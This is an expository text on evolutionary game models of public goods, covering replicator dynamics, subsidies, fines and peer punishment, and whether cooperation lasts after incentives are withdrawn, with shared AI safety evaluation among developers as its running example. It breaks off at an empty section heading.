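# Whether cooperation lasts after subsidies and punishment are withdrawn: evolutionary game models and the evidence

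## The public goods game, the replicator equation and the two free-rider problems

A public good, such as clean air, is something that people can use without using it up and that nobody can withhold from others once it exists. People benefit from it whether or not they contribute, so each person does best by leaving the cost to others, which economists call free riding. Governments, foundations and trade associations often subsidise those who contribute or fine those who do not. Contributions may well rise while these incentives last. Evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours spread through a population, offers a way to work out whether people will go on contributing after the incentives end.

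The running example is shared safety evaluation of AI models. A developer tests models for dangerous behaviour and passes on the findings so that others can check their own systems for the same flaws. It pays for the staff and computing, but all the developers benefit. More generally, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company bears the costs of its safety measures alone but cannot capture all of their benefits, so it may underinvest and rely on the investments of others. Shared evaluation only partly fits the definition of a public good, because a developer can keep its findings secret. In this example, contributing therefore means both testing models and sharing the findings.

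### The game

In the public goods game, $N$ players each decide whether to pay an amount $c$ into a common pool. The experimenter, or nature, multiplies the pool by $r$, and the group divides the result equally among all its members, whether they paid or not. A player who pays is a cooperator. A player who keeps the money is a defector, or first-order free rider. In a group with $j$ cooperators the payoffs are

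$$\pi_D = \frac{rcj}{N}, \qquad \pi_C = \frac{rcj}{N} - c.$$

The game is a dilemma only if the multiplier lies between 1 and $N$. Below 1, as *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) points out, contributions bring society no benefit, and above $N$ a player always earns more by contributing.

Now hold the other players' choices fixed and let one player contribute. The player pays $c$ and gets $rc/N$ of it back as a share of the enlarged pool. The difference is the net cost of cooperating:

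$$k = c\left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right).$$

*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012) derives the same quantity under another symbol. It does not depend on how many others contribute.

If $N = 5$, $c = 1$ and $r = 3$, then $k = 0.4$. Five developers each choose whether to spend one unit on an evaluation, and every evaluation is worth 0.6 to each of the five, including the developer who ran it. A developer's payoff depends on the others' choices as follows.

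| Other cooperators in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Payoff from defecting | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

In every column, a player earns 0.4 more by defecting than by contributing. Universal defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only state in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Everyone earns 0 in that state, although everyone would earn 2 if all contributed.

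### From payoffs to population shares

The table shows what a calculating player would choose. Evolutionary game theory asks less of the players. Each carries a strategy, and, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, put it, strategies with high payoffs spread, whether through inheritance, learning or copying. Let $x$ be the share of cooperators in a very large population from which groups of $N$ form at random. Write $f_C$ and $f_D$ for the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, and $\bar f$ for the average over everyone. The replicator equation is

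$$\dot{x} = x(f_C - \bar f) = x(1-x)(f_C - f_D).$$

Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows at a relative rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. In the public goods game, defectors earn $k$ more than cooperators at every cooperator share $x$. The payoff difference is therefore $f_C - f_D = -k$, which gives $\dot{x} = -k\,x(1-x)$, and the ratio of cooperators to defectors is multiplied by $e^{-kt}$ over a time $t$. With $k = 0.4$, cooperation falls from 90% to 10% in about 11 units of time.

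The unit of time depends on how payoff is interpreted. Biologists take payoff to be number of offspring, so time runs in generations. For companies, imitation is the more natural interpretation, and it leads to the same equation. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, models imitation by drawing two players at random, comparing what each earned in its latest game, and letting the one that earned less copy the other with a probability proportional to the difference. As the population grows without limit, the shares of the strategies follow the replicator equation, apart from a change in time scale. The proof covers games in groups as well as in pairs. It requires this proportionality because otherwise the luck of landing in a generous or a stingy group would not average out.

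Many simulations instead use the Fermi rule, under which the chance of copying another player is an S-shaped function of the payoff difference, and players sometimes copy someone who earns less. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, use it to model whether AI researchers keep to ethics guidelines, and they say it reproduces the replicator dynamic at one setting. Fontanari's derivation contradicts this, since it implies that no curved rule gives the replicator equation exactly. The disagreement matters little for long-run outcomes when players compare average payoffs. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the main stability results hold for any imitation process in which strategies with higher payoffs always grow faster.

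Population size matters more. Within any single group, a cooperator earns less than the defectors by the full $c$, which is 1 here. The gap falls to 0.4 only through comparisons with players in other groups. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* that in a population of finite size $M$, selection favours cooperation only if $r$ exceeds $N(M-1)/(M-N)$, when payoffs have a weak influence on copying and players rarely experiment. For groups of five, this threshold is about 5.2 in a population of 100, close to the textbook value of 5, but 9 in a population of ten. There are few developers of advanced AI, so if they compare themselves with each other, $k = 0.4$ probably understates the pull towards defection.

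### Rest points, stability and basins of attraction

A rest point is a value of $x$ at which the shares stop changing. Under imitation, $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ are always rest points, because nobody can copy a strategy that nobody plays. Hofbauer and Sigmund call a rest point stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if the population also returns to it. In the public goods game, universal defection is asymptotically stable but universal cooperation is unstable. Once a mistake or a new entrant introduces the first defector, defection spreads until nobody cooperates.

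With two strategies there are few other possibilities. One strategy can take over, as defection does here, or the two can settle at a stable mixture. The game can also be bistable, meaning that both pure states are stable and an unstable rest point $x^*$ lies between them. The starting points that lead to a stable state are its basin of attraction, and $x^*$ is the border between the two basins. In the degenerate case, both strategies earn the same at every $x$. Every mixture is then a rest point, so the shares do not return to their earlier values after a disturbance. In a finite population they wander at random, which is called neutral drift.

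Bistability requires a change in the game, such as a multiplier that rises with the number of contributors. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) gives the stability conditions for a linear rise from $r_1$ with one contributor to $r_N$ with a full group. Universal defection is stable if $r_1 < N$, and universal cooperation is stable if $2r_N > N + r_1$. If the multiplier in a group of five rises linearly from 3 to 4.5, both conditions hold, since 3 is below 5 and 9 exceeds 8. The payoff gap becomes $f_C - f_D = -0.4 + 0.6x$, which changes sign at $x^* = 2/3$. Cooperation therefore spreads to the whole population if more than two-thirds initially cooperate, and disappears if fewer do.

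Shared evaluation might have rising returns of this kind, for example if findings become easier to use once every developer tests in the same way, but this is a supposition. LaCroix and Mohseni get a similar result from a model with a threshold, in which everyone in a group risks losing part of what they have if too few members follow the norm. Universal defection is the only stable state under some settings of the model, but under others there is also a stable mix of followers and violators.

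### Who pays for the incentive, and when

In these models, the form of an incentive makes no difference to the player who receives it. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, shows that only the sum of the reward for cooperating and the punishment for defecting matters. In the public goods game, that sum has to exceed $k$. With the standard numbers, a subsidy of 0.3 combined with a fine of 0.2 has the same effect as a subsidy of 0.5 alone.

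For whoever supplies the incentive the form matters a great deal.

| Incentive | Who pays to apply it | When the cost arises |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | An institution outside the game | For every cooperator, in every round |
| Fine from outside | An institution outside the game | When it watches for defectors and collects from them |
| Peer punishment | Individual group members | With each fine they impose |
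| Pool punishment | Members who fund an enforcing body | In advance, whether or not anyone defects |
| Third-party punishment | Someone whom the defection did not harm | With each fine that person imposes |

A developer engages in peer punishment when it refuses to work with a rival that hides its findings, and loses business by refusing. In pool punishment, the developers instead pay yearly dues to an inspectorate that can impose fines. *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2013) notes that most earlier research dealt with peer punishment and only a minority with pool punishment.

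Oliver's main result is that subsidies cost more as cooperation spreads, while punishments cost less. Suppose an incentive is worth 0.5 per person, costs its supplier the same amount, and applies to a group of five. As a subsidy, it costs 2.5 when everyone cooperates and nothing when nobody does. As a punishment, it costs 2.5 when everyone defects and nothing when nobody does, apart from the cost of making the threat and monitoring people. A subsidy is therefore most expensive when it has succeeded, which gives the funder a reason to end it. Fines cost little by then, but detecting defectors still costs something, and Oliver argues that paying for detection can become irrational once enough people cooperate without it. Enforcement then lapses, and defection grows until it threatens the public good and enforcement is worth its cost again. She sees such cycles in law enforcement and in the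 immunization of schoolchildren.

### The second-order free-rider problem

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational members of a large group contribute to a common good only if a selective incentive, one that treats contributors and non-contributors differently, makes it worth their while. When the players have to supply that incentive themselves, they may have no reason to do so. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer objected in 1970 that if collective action is irrational, supplying the incentive for it must be irrational too. Oliver thought they had overlooked that the costs and benefits of applying an incentive generally differ from those of contributing, so a person may have good reason to reward or punish others even when contributing would not be worthwhile.

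But Oliver conceded the main point of the objection, that an incentive which raises contributions is itself a public good. It benefits the whole group, so anyone can leave others to provide it. She called its use a "higher-order" collective-action decision. Others can reward or punish those who apply the incentive, but somebody has to provide those further rewards and punishments too. In Oliver's example of workplace charity drives, organisers court business leaders with lunches and public thanks so that the leaders will press their employees to give.

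In 1986 the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi distinguished elementary cooperation, which is contributing to the good itself, from instrumental cooperation, which is contributing to a system that sanctions people who do not contribute to the good. He argued that large groups have to rely on the instrumental kind because their members cannot monitor each other. The problem had its present name by 1989, when the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn published *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*. He found cooperation in sanctioning surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in contributing. He also gave hypocrisy, which he understood as enforcing on others a duty that one does not meet oneself, a possibly crucial transitional role in starting collective action.

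In current models, the second-order free rider is a cooperator who contributes but never punishes. In the payoffs used by Wang and colleagues, a punisher contributes as much as a cooperator and also pays for one fine per defector in the group, so the punisher earns less by exactly that amount. When there are no defectors, the two earn the same, and nothing in the payoffs keeps the punishers' share stable. With pool punishment, the cooperator always has an advantage, because punishers owe their dues even when no one defects. The players avoid this problem for as long as an outside institution pays for the punishment.

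### What can happen after withdrawal

Let $v$ be the outside incentive, the sum of any subsidy and any fine. The replicator equation becomes $\dot{x} = x(1-x)(v - k)$, and cooperation spreads whenever $v$ exceeds $k$. Withdrawal sets $v$ to zero and leaves the rest of the game unchanged. In some models the incentive varies with $x$. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of population and institutional rewards in public goods games* (2023), for example, the reward per cooperator shrinks as cooperators multiply, and at full cooperation it is $1/N$ of what a lone cooperator receives. Removing such an incentive still leaves a payoff gap of $-k$.

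Once an incentive is withdrawn, cooperation can stay at or near the level it reached under the incentive, return to its level before the incentive began, or fall below that earlier level. In the last case, the incentive has done lasting harm.

Distinguishing persistence from return requires a long period of observation. In the linear game with $k = 0.4$, a population that is 99% cooperative at withdrawal takes about 6 units of time to fall below 90% cooperation and more than 11 to fall to 50%. An observer who stops early will record persistence in a population that is moving towards universal defection.

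In the linear game, cooperation eventually falls to zero with or without an earlier incentive, so withdrawing one cannot leave cooperation below its old level in the long run. Such a fall requires a group that was already contributing voluntarily, as people often do. Oliver cites an experiment by Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames in which high-school students generally thought it fair to contribute more than half of what they had. The incentive must also have changed something besides the share of cooperators. Oliver suggests that people who have been fined may come to resent benefiting those who fined them, which raises their subjective cost of cooperating, and that people who lose a reward they had come to expect tend to feel punished. In the model, $k$ would then be higher after withdrawal than before the incentive began.

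## What a temporary subsidy or fine from outside leaves behind

Suppose a foundation pays each developer a subsidy for every evaluation it runs and shares, then stops after some years. The developers have only two strategies, cooperating and defecting, and none punishes the others. Whether cooperation lasts depends on the share of cooperators when the subsidy ends and on whether cooperators or defectors then earn more. The subsidy's history matters only through the share of cooperators it produced.

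### The linear game: delay without permanence

With a subsidy of $s$ per cooperator, the share of cooperators in the linear public goods game follows $\dot{x} = x(1-x)(s-k)$. The path of $x$ is S-shaped, but the logarithm of the ratio of cooperators to defectors changes at a constant rate:

$$L = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}, \qquad \dot{L} = \frac{\dot{x}}{x(1-x)} = s-k.$$

After the foundation stops paying, $\dot{L} = -k$. Cooperation, measured by $L$, therefore rises at a constant rate during the payments and falls at a constant rate afterward.

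Let $k = 0.4$ as before, let $s = 0.6$, and let 10% of the developers cooperate at the start. For cooperation to reach 99%, $L$ has to rise from −2.20 to 4.60, which takes about 34 units of time at a rate of 0.2. When the foundation stops, $L$ falls at a rate of 0.4. Cooperation drops to 50% after about 11.5 units and returns to 10% after about 17, so the decline takes half as long as the rise.

A longer subsidy delays the decline but cannot prevent it. Paying the subsidy for another 11.6 units of time would raise cooperation from 99% to 99.9%, and the fall to 50% would then take 5.8 units longer. Each extra unit of time under the subsidy lengthens the decline by $(s-k)/k$ units, which is half a unit here. A larger subsidy only speeds up the rise. At $s = 1.2$, cooperation reaches 99% in 8.5 units instead of 34, but the fall from 99% to 50% still takes 11.5, because its speed depends only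 on $k$.

Phasing the subsidy out gradually does not help either. If the subsidy varies over time, then

$$L(t) = L(0) + \int_0^t s(\tau)\,d\tau - kt,$$

so at any date $L$ depends on the total paid per cooperator up to then, whatever the timing. Suppose the foundation starts at 99% cooperation and lowers the subsidy evenly from 0.6 to zero over 30 units. Cooperation goes on rising for the first 10 units, while the subsidy still exceeds 0.4. It then drops to 83% by the end of the taper and to 50% four units later. The foundation could have reached 50% on the same date by paying the full subsidy for another 15 units and then stopping at once. A taper does have one practical advantage: cooperation begins to fall while the foundation is still paying, so the foundation can see the decline and change its plans.

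### A game whose returns rise with participation

The outcome is different if contributing becomes more rewarding as more players contribute. Let the multiplier in a group of five climb in equal steps from 3 with one contributor to 5.5 with five. A lone cooperator still earns 0.4 less than a defector, exactly as in the linear game, but in a fully cooperative population a cooperator earns 0.6 more. The payoff gap is $x - 0.4$, and without a subsidy

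$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(x-0.4).$$

The game is bistable, with the border between the two basins at 40%.

The same subsidy of 0.6 raises the gap to $x + 0.2$, which is positive at every $x$. Starting from 10%, cooperation passes 35% after 4.0 units of time, 40% after 4.4 and 45% after 4.7. If the foundation stops at 35%, cooperators earn 0.05 less than defectors, and cooperation falls back to 10% within about 10 units. If it stops at 45%, less than one unit later, cooperators earn 0.05 more, and cooperation rises unaided to 99% in about 15 units. The programme that fails spends 0.47 per developer in the population and the one that succeeds spends 0.63, whereas bringing the linear game to 99% costs 13.5 and has no lasting effect.

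In this game, the foundation can taper the subsidy as cooperation spreads, because the subsidy only has to exceed $0.4 - x$. It can fall from a little over 0.3 at the start to a little over 0.1 when 30% cooperate. But a subsidy that is too small at the start fails however long it lasts. At 10% cooperation, a constant subsidy of 0.2 leaves cooperators earning 0.1 less than defectors, so their share shrinks from the first day.

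A careful funder would keep paying until the share of cooperators is some way past the border. If defectors replace a tenth of the population, for instance because new firms enter, a share of 42% falls to 37.8% and cooperation collapses. The share has to be above 44.4% before such a shock for cooperation to survive it. The funder also has to know where the border is, and will usually have only an estimate.

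Suspending the subsidy briefly can help show which game people are playing. At 60% cooperation, the share of cooperators then falls at a rate of about 0.10 per unit of time in the linear game and rises at about 0.05 in the game with rising returns. The same test at 99% is much less informative, because change is slow in both games when almost everyone does the same thing.

### The cost of a subsidy and of an equal fine

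A fine of 0.6 moves $x$ exactly as a subsidy of 0.6 does, and the replicator equation puts numbers on Oliver's point that their costs run in opposite directions. The institution pays the subsidy to a share $x$ of the population but imposes the fine on a share $1-x$. Suppose that imposing a fine costs the institution as much as the defector loses. In the linear game, raising cooperation from $x_0$ to $x_1$ then costs, per member of the population,

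$$\text{subsidy: } \frac{s}{s-k}\ln\frac{1-x_0}{1-x_1}, \qquad \text{fine: } \frac{s}{s-k}\ln\frac{x_1}{x_0}.$$

With $k = 0.4$ and an incentive of 0.6, the amounts are as follows.

| Stage | Subsidy throughout | Fine throughout | Subsidy up to 50%, then fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 50% | 1.8 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| From 50% to 99% | 11.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 13.5 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

All three policies take 34 units of time to reach 99% cooperation. An incentive of 0.4 is then enough to keep it there. This costs 0.396 per member per unit of time as a subsidy and 0.004 as a fine. The fine remains cheaper unless monitoring for defectors costs more than 0.39 per member. A funder that cannot afford a permanent subsidy may therefore be able to afford a permanent threat of fines. In the linear game, this comes closest to lasting cooperation at low cost, but it does not count as withdrawal because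 the threat has to stay credible.

Duong, Durbac and Han (2025) include a mixed scheme of this kind in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*. In each generation, the institution either rewards all cooperators or punishes all defectors, whichever costs less. If reward and punishment are equally efficient, it switches between the two when half the population cooperates.

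Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, simulate 50 players in a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player counterpart of the public goods game. They measure total welfare as the players' combined payoffs minus what the institution spends. Rewards and fines of equal size and efficiency produce the same level of cooperation, but rewards leave total welfare positive under a much wider range of conditions. This is because a reward moves money from the institution to a cooperator, while a fine costs the institution money and also takes money from a defector. In the simulations, fines produce positive welfare only if each unit spent takes more than two units from a defector.

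Han and colleagues find that if each unit of spending delivers only 0.7 units of reward, welfare is highest when the incentive gets about half of the population to cooperate, rather than everyone. An institution aiming for that level would have to keep paying indefinitely, because without an incentive, defectors in their game earn about 1 more than cooperators.

### Institutions that divide a fixed budget

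So far the incentive per person has stayed the same while the institution's spending varied. Many models reverse this and fix the budget. Sasaki (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation*, gives the institution an amount $b$ for each group member. It either divides the total equally among the cooperators as rewards or uses it to fine the defectors in equal parts. In a group of five, a lone defector loses $5b$, but five defectors lose only $b$ each. Players in this model receive nothing back from their own contributions, so the net cost of cooperating is the full $c$. When everyone has to take part, the payoff gap under fines is

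$$f_C - f_D = -c + b\,(1 + x + x^2 + \dots + x^{N-1}).$$

Under rewards, $1-x$ replaces $x$ in the sum, so the gap grows with $x$ under fines and shrinks with $x$ under rewards.

With $N = 5$ and $c = 1$, a budget below 0.2 per member does not change the long-run outcome, and a budget above 1 leads to full cooperation, whether it is spent on fines or rewards. Between these values, the outcome depends on which is used. A budget of 0.5 spent on fines makes the game bistable, so cooperation takes over if more than about 52% cooperate at the start and dies out if fewer do. The same budget spent on rewards leads to a stable mixture with about 48% cooperators from any starting point at which both strategies are present.

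In both Sasaki's model and the game with rising returns, a population that has passed the border goes on to full cooperation and recovers from small disturbances. But in Sasaki's model the fine creates the border. Setting $b$ to zero removes the fine and leaves a gap of $-c$ at every $x$, so the cooperative basin vanishes and even a population with 99% cooperators moves towards universal defection. A funder who sees that cooperation has become stable therefore also needs to know whether the stability comes from the game itself or from the threat of a fine.

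Once nearly everyone cooperates, the institution can cut its budget for fines to about a fifth of its original size, but not to zero. It needs more than 1 per member when almost no one cooperates, but anything above 0.2 per member is enough when almost everyone does, because a lone defector would be fined the group's whole budget. The smaller the budget, the smaller the shock that ends cooperation. At 0.25 per member, cooperation recovers if more than about 89% still cooperate after a disturbance.

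Sasaki then allows players to stay out. Participants pay the institution an entrance fee, and those who stay out earn nothing. For developers, staying out would mean leaving the evaluation scheme, without contributing to it or using its findings. Any budget for fines above $c/N$ now leads to full cooperation in the long run from any starting point, so a large initial share of cooperators is no longer needed. This result requires that mutual cooperation is worth more than the fee and that small random changes in behaviour occasionally occur. Players abandon a scheme full of defectors because it gives them nothing for their fee. Once most players are outside, a few who enter and cooperate do better than those who stay out, and the fine can prevent defectors from exploiting them.

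Voluntary membership does not remove the need for the fine. Without an incentive, cooperators do better than outsiders, defectors do better than cooperators, and outsiders do better than players in a scheme full of defectors. The population keeps returning to a state where nobody takes part, and cooperation appears only in brief bursts. Withdrawing the fine would therefore cause members to leave, whereas under compulsory membership they would stay but stop contributing. Voluntary membership does not help with rewards either. With an entrance fee of 0.5 and a multiplier of 3, reward budgets between 0.20 and about 0.28 per member sustain partial cooperation if membership is compulsory, but everyone leaves if it is voluntary.

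A fixed budget has a larger effect on each person when it is divided among fewer people, so an institution does best to reward cooperators while cooperators are rare and fine defectors once defectors are rare. Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) prove in *First carrot, then stick* that this policy gives cooperators the largest possible advantage at every level of cooperation $x$. The institution should switch at 50% cooperation if rewards and fines are equally efficient, and earlier if fines are more efficient. The switching point does not depend on the size of the budget or the multiplier, so an institution can follow the rule without knowing exactly how valuable the public good is.

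The switching policy roughly halves the budget needed to guarantee full cooperation. Players in this model receive a share of their own contribution, so with groups of five, a cost of 1 and a multiplier of 2, the net cost of cooperating is 0.6. Rewards alone or fines alone guarantee full cooperation from any mixed starting point only if the budget exceeds 0.6 per member. With the switch, the incentive is weakest when 50% of players cooperate. Even then it is worth 1.94 times the budget per member, so a budget of about 0.31 per member is enough. Chen and colleagues also calculate that the switching policy has the lowest total cost both for spreading cooperation from a single cooperator and for restoring it after a single defector appears. The same advantages appear in their simulations of 10,000 players on a grid, where each player interacts only with neighbours.

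Under this policy, cooperation lasts only while the institution remains able to restore it. The institution spends almost nothing while everyone cooperates, but it keeps a budget in reserve and uses it whenever someone defects. Without that reserve, defectors would earn 0.6 more than cooperators at every $x$, and cooperation would start to decline as soon as the first defector appeared.

### Small populations, and the wait for the first defector

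Under the replicator equation, which assumes an infinitely large population, a subsidy can bring cooperation close to 100% but not to 100%. In a finite group, such as ten developers, everyone can cooperate, which leaves no defector to imitate. Cooperation may therefore last for a while after the subsidy ends, even though defecting would give a higher payoff.

Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*, study this situation with the Fermi rule. Players very rarely try a new strategy on their own, so the population is nearly always uniform. In a population of $M$ players, a cooperator earns less than a defector by

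$$k_M = c\left(1 - \frac{r(M-N)}{N(M-1)}\right).$$

If $v$ is the outside incentive and $\beta$ measures how strongly payoffs influence copying, the ratio of time spent in full cooperation to time spent in full defection is

$$e^{\beta(M-1)(v-k_M)}.$$

For ten developers in groups of five, with $c = 1$, $r = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, the disadvantage $k_M$ is 0.67. The subsidy of 0.6 that brought a large population to 99% cooperation leaves these ten developers cooperating only about 35% of the time. A subsidy of 1 raises this to 95%, and removing the subsidy ($v = 0$ in the formula) lowers it to about 0.25%. The population cooperates more than half of the time only while the incentive exceeds $k_M$, so the incentive has to remain in place.

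These are long-run averages, however, and cooperation can last a long time before it collapses. All ten developers still cooperate immediately after the subsidy is withdrawn, and nothing changes until one of them tries defecting. Under the Fermi rule, that lone defector has a 49% chance of eventually converting the other nine, compared with about 1.5% while the subsidy of 1 was in force. On average, cooperation ends after about two such attempts. If there is one such attempt every five years, cooperation lasts about ten years after the subsidy stops, and an evaluator who looked at the scheme after three years would probably see no decline.

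Duong and Han prove that rewarding cooperators costs less than punishing defectors if the incentive is smaller than a threshold $k_M$, and more if it is larger. This is because a weak incentive leaves few cooperators to reward, while a strong one leaves few defectors to punish. But they count costs only while the population contains both cooperators and defectors, so the comparison understates the cost of a subsidy that continues after everyone cooperates.

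They also find that the smallest incentive that reaches a target is not always the cheapest. In their smallest example, three players meet in pairs, and each can pay 1 to give the other 1.8. Payoffs strongly influence whom players copy ($\beta = 10$). Keeping the population cooperative 70% of the time requires a reward of at least 1.94, with an expected total cost of 26.4. A reward of about 2.16 lowers the total to 25.6, because the population spends less time in mixed states, where the institution has to pay. When payoffs influence copying only weakly, the smallest sufficient incentive is the cheapest.

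Duong, Durbac and Han extend the analysis to games in which the payoff gap depends on how many players cooperate, such as the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best choice if the partner cooperates but leaves a player worse off if the partner does not. In the formula for the long-run ratio, the payoff gap averaged over all mixed states replaces $-k_M$. For a large population with the gap $x - 0.4$, this average is about 0.1, so the population will spend most of its time cooperating even without any incentive. In the bistable game of the previous section, with the gap $-0.4 + 0.6x$, the average is about −0.1. Full cooperation is stable there too, but over a very long time chance disturbances will favour defection.

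For a funder, the long-run average matters less than how long the population takes to move from one state to the other. In a bistable game, a single defector in a cooperative population earns less than the others, so defection spreads only if a series of chance events carries the population across the border between the two states. This is less likely in larger populations. If a subsidy ends when the population is well past the border, cooperation in practice lasts when there are many players, but with only ten, a few developers that change course together can undo it.

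### Incentives that respond to the state of the environment

Some institutions adjust their incentives to the condition of the resource they protect. A fisheries agency may enforce its rules strictly when stocks are low and relax them when the fish return. Withdrawal is part of such a policy, because the incentive weakens once the resource recovers.

*Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (Cao, Hua and Liu, 2026) compares fines that apply when a shared resource is scarce with fines that apply when it is abundant. Pairs of players play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation restores the resource and defection depletes it. The resource recovers only while the share of cooperators is above a certain level, which is 83% in the numerical examples. Under the scarcity policy, the fine falls in proportion as the resource recovers and reaches zero when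 the resource is full.

With this policy, full cooperation and a full resource are never stable together, however large the fine. As the population approaches that state, the fine disappears and defecting again gives the higher payoff. In one example, a fine of 1 leaves half the population cooperating and the resource exhausted, since half is well short of the 83% needed to sustain it. In another, with different payoffs and a fine of 2.5, cooperation and the resource rise and fall endlessly. Still larger fines can stabilize some cooperation and some of the resource, but only for some payoff structures.

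Fines imposed when the resource is abundant do better. Full cooperation with a full resource is stable if the fine exceeds the temptation to defect, which is the extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator when the resource is abundant. Total collapse is also stable, because the fine fades when the resource runs out. In one of the examples, a population that starts with 90% cooperators and 70% of the resource reaches full cooperation, while another that starts with 35% cooperators and 30% of the resource collapses.

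Cao and colleagues conclude that penalties should come early, while conditions are still good. Their equations also imply that penalties should not end when conditions become good, because the state of full cooperation and full abundance becomes unstable if the fine drops to zero. This result depends on their assumption that defecting has a higher payoff than cooperating even when the resource is plentiful. If abundance instead made cooperation the best response to a cooperative partner, that state would be stable without a fine in the same equations, and the institution could withdraw once the resource had recovered.

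*Dynamic incentives and environmental feedback in public goods games* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models an incentive that grows with success instead of fading. Players on a square grid belong to overlapping groups of five, and each group's pool pays a bonus to all its members. The bonus rises step by step while the number of cooperators in the group is above a threshold and falls while it is below. Defectors receive the same bonus as cooperators, so it does not make cooperating more profitable than defecting within a group. It still helps cooperation because players also copy neighbours who belong to other groups. Clusters of cooperators build up high bonuses, so defectors at their edges see neighbours who earn more than they do.

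With a multiplier of 3.2 and half the players starting as cooperators, cooperation falls to almost zero within about ten steps. Bonuses still build up in groups where the number of cooperators exceeds the threshold, and if the threshold is high enough, cooperation returns and stabilizes after about 1,000 steps. With a threshold of one cooperator, it reappears briefly and then dies out. A threshold of four, at which a bonus grows only if all five members cooperate, gives the best results. A low threshold also rewards groups made up mostly of defectors, so it does little to set cooperative clusters apart.

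Without the bonus, cooperation in this model requires a multiplier of about 3.75. Above that value, cooperators can survive without the bonus by clustering together, so removing it should do little harm. At 3.2, removing it restores the rules under which cooperation dies out. Hu and colleagues never remove the bonus, so they do not test how quickly cooperation would decline once established.

The source of the bonus also matters. Hu and colleagues describe it as something the shared resource generates when people look after it. If so, no funder can withdraw it, and it works like the rising returns in the two-strategy game. If an outside body pays it, the body's bill is largest when every group cooperates, and below a multiplier of 3.75 it probably cannot stop paying.

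## Punishers among the players, and how their numbers decline

So far only an institution could fine defectors, and the fines ended when it stopped paying for them. Players can also punish each other. For example, a developer that refuses to work with a secretive rival can keep refusing after the foundation closes its programme. A temporary subsidy may therefore leave behind punishers as well as a high level of cooperation. Whether cooperation outlasts it depends on how many punishers there are when the subsidy ends and how long they last.

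### Two thresholds

Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the shares of cooperators, defectors and punishers. Each punisher fines every defector in its group an amount $b$, at a cost to itself of $g$ per fine. Everyone has $N-1$ partners, so the average payoffs differ by

$$f_C - f_D = (N-1)bz - k, \qquad f_P - f_C = -(N-1)gy.$$

With groups of five, $k = 0.4$, a fine of 0.6 and a cost of 0.2 per fine, the differences are $2.4z - 0.4$ and $-0.8y$.

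Suppose first that there are no cooperators, so everyone is either a punisher or a defector. Punishers then earn $3.2z - 1.2$ more than defectors, which is positive when their share $z$ exceeds 0.375. Below that share, punishers earn less than defectors because there are too few of them for the number of defectors they have to fine.

When almost everyone contributes, some as cooperators and some as punishers, a single defector earns less than the cooperators if $z$ exceeds $k/((N-1)b)$, which is about 0.167. The cost of punishing does not affect this second threshold, because there is hardly anyone to punish. It does raise the first threshold, which in general is $(k + (N-1)g)/((N-1)(b+g))$.

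If 30% of the players are punishers when the foundation stops paying, a rare defector earns 0.32 less than a cooperator, instead of 0.4 more, so defection does not spread. Peer punishment therefore makes the game bistable even without the outside incentive, and a temporary programme can in principle move the population permanently from one basin of attraction to the other.

In *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use*, Sethi and Somanathan (1996) proved the general result for villagers who share a forest, pasture or fishery. In their model, defectors overharvest, cooperators show restraint, and enforcers show restraint and punish every defector. Universal defection is always stable under the replicator equation. If the punishments a defector suffers in a population of enforcers outweigh the gain from overharvesting, there is also a continuous range of stable states without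 defectors, from enforcers alone to a mixture of cooperators and just enough enforcers to deter defection. The length of this range does not depend on how much payoff enforcers lose by punishing, but the size of its basin of attraction does. In the public goods game used here, the range covers every mixture of cooperators and punishers with more than 16.7% punishers.

Bistability can also let a temporary change do lasting harm. Sethi and Somanathan point out that a temporary rise in the price of the resource can push a community into universal defection that persists after the price falls.

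Their historical case, the forests of Kumaun in northern India, includes a withdrawal. Villages had long managed these forests as common property, under customs and sometimes strict rules. Between 1911 and 1917 the colonial government took over vast areas and restricted what villagers could take, which led to mass protests and huge fires. In 1925 it lifted almost all restrictions on the less valuable oak forests, for every resident of Kumaun. The old village rules did not come back. Over the next five years villagers cut the oaks at an unprecedented rate, including in areas that had belonged to other villages. Cooperation fell below its level before the state stepped in. But besides ending its own enforcement, the government had opened the forests to everyone, which put the law on the side of those who broke the old customs. The case therefore shows what happens when an outside authority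 disables the local punishers before it leaves, and is weaker evidence about withdrawal alone.

*Punishing and abstaining for public goods* (Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund, 2006) models a joint enterprise that players may stay out of. An earlier model had suggested that this option helps punishers take over the whole population. Brandt and colleagues instead found that the population either becomes a mixture of punishing and non-punishing cooperators or oscillates endlessly without any punishers. A voluntary scheme that has lost its punishers would then behave much like Sasaki's voluntary scheme without its fine.

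### A subsidy can drive out the punishers

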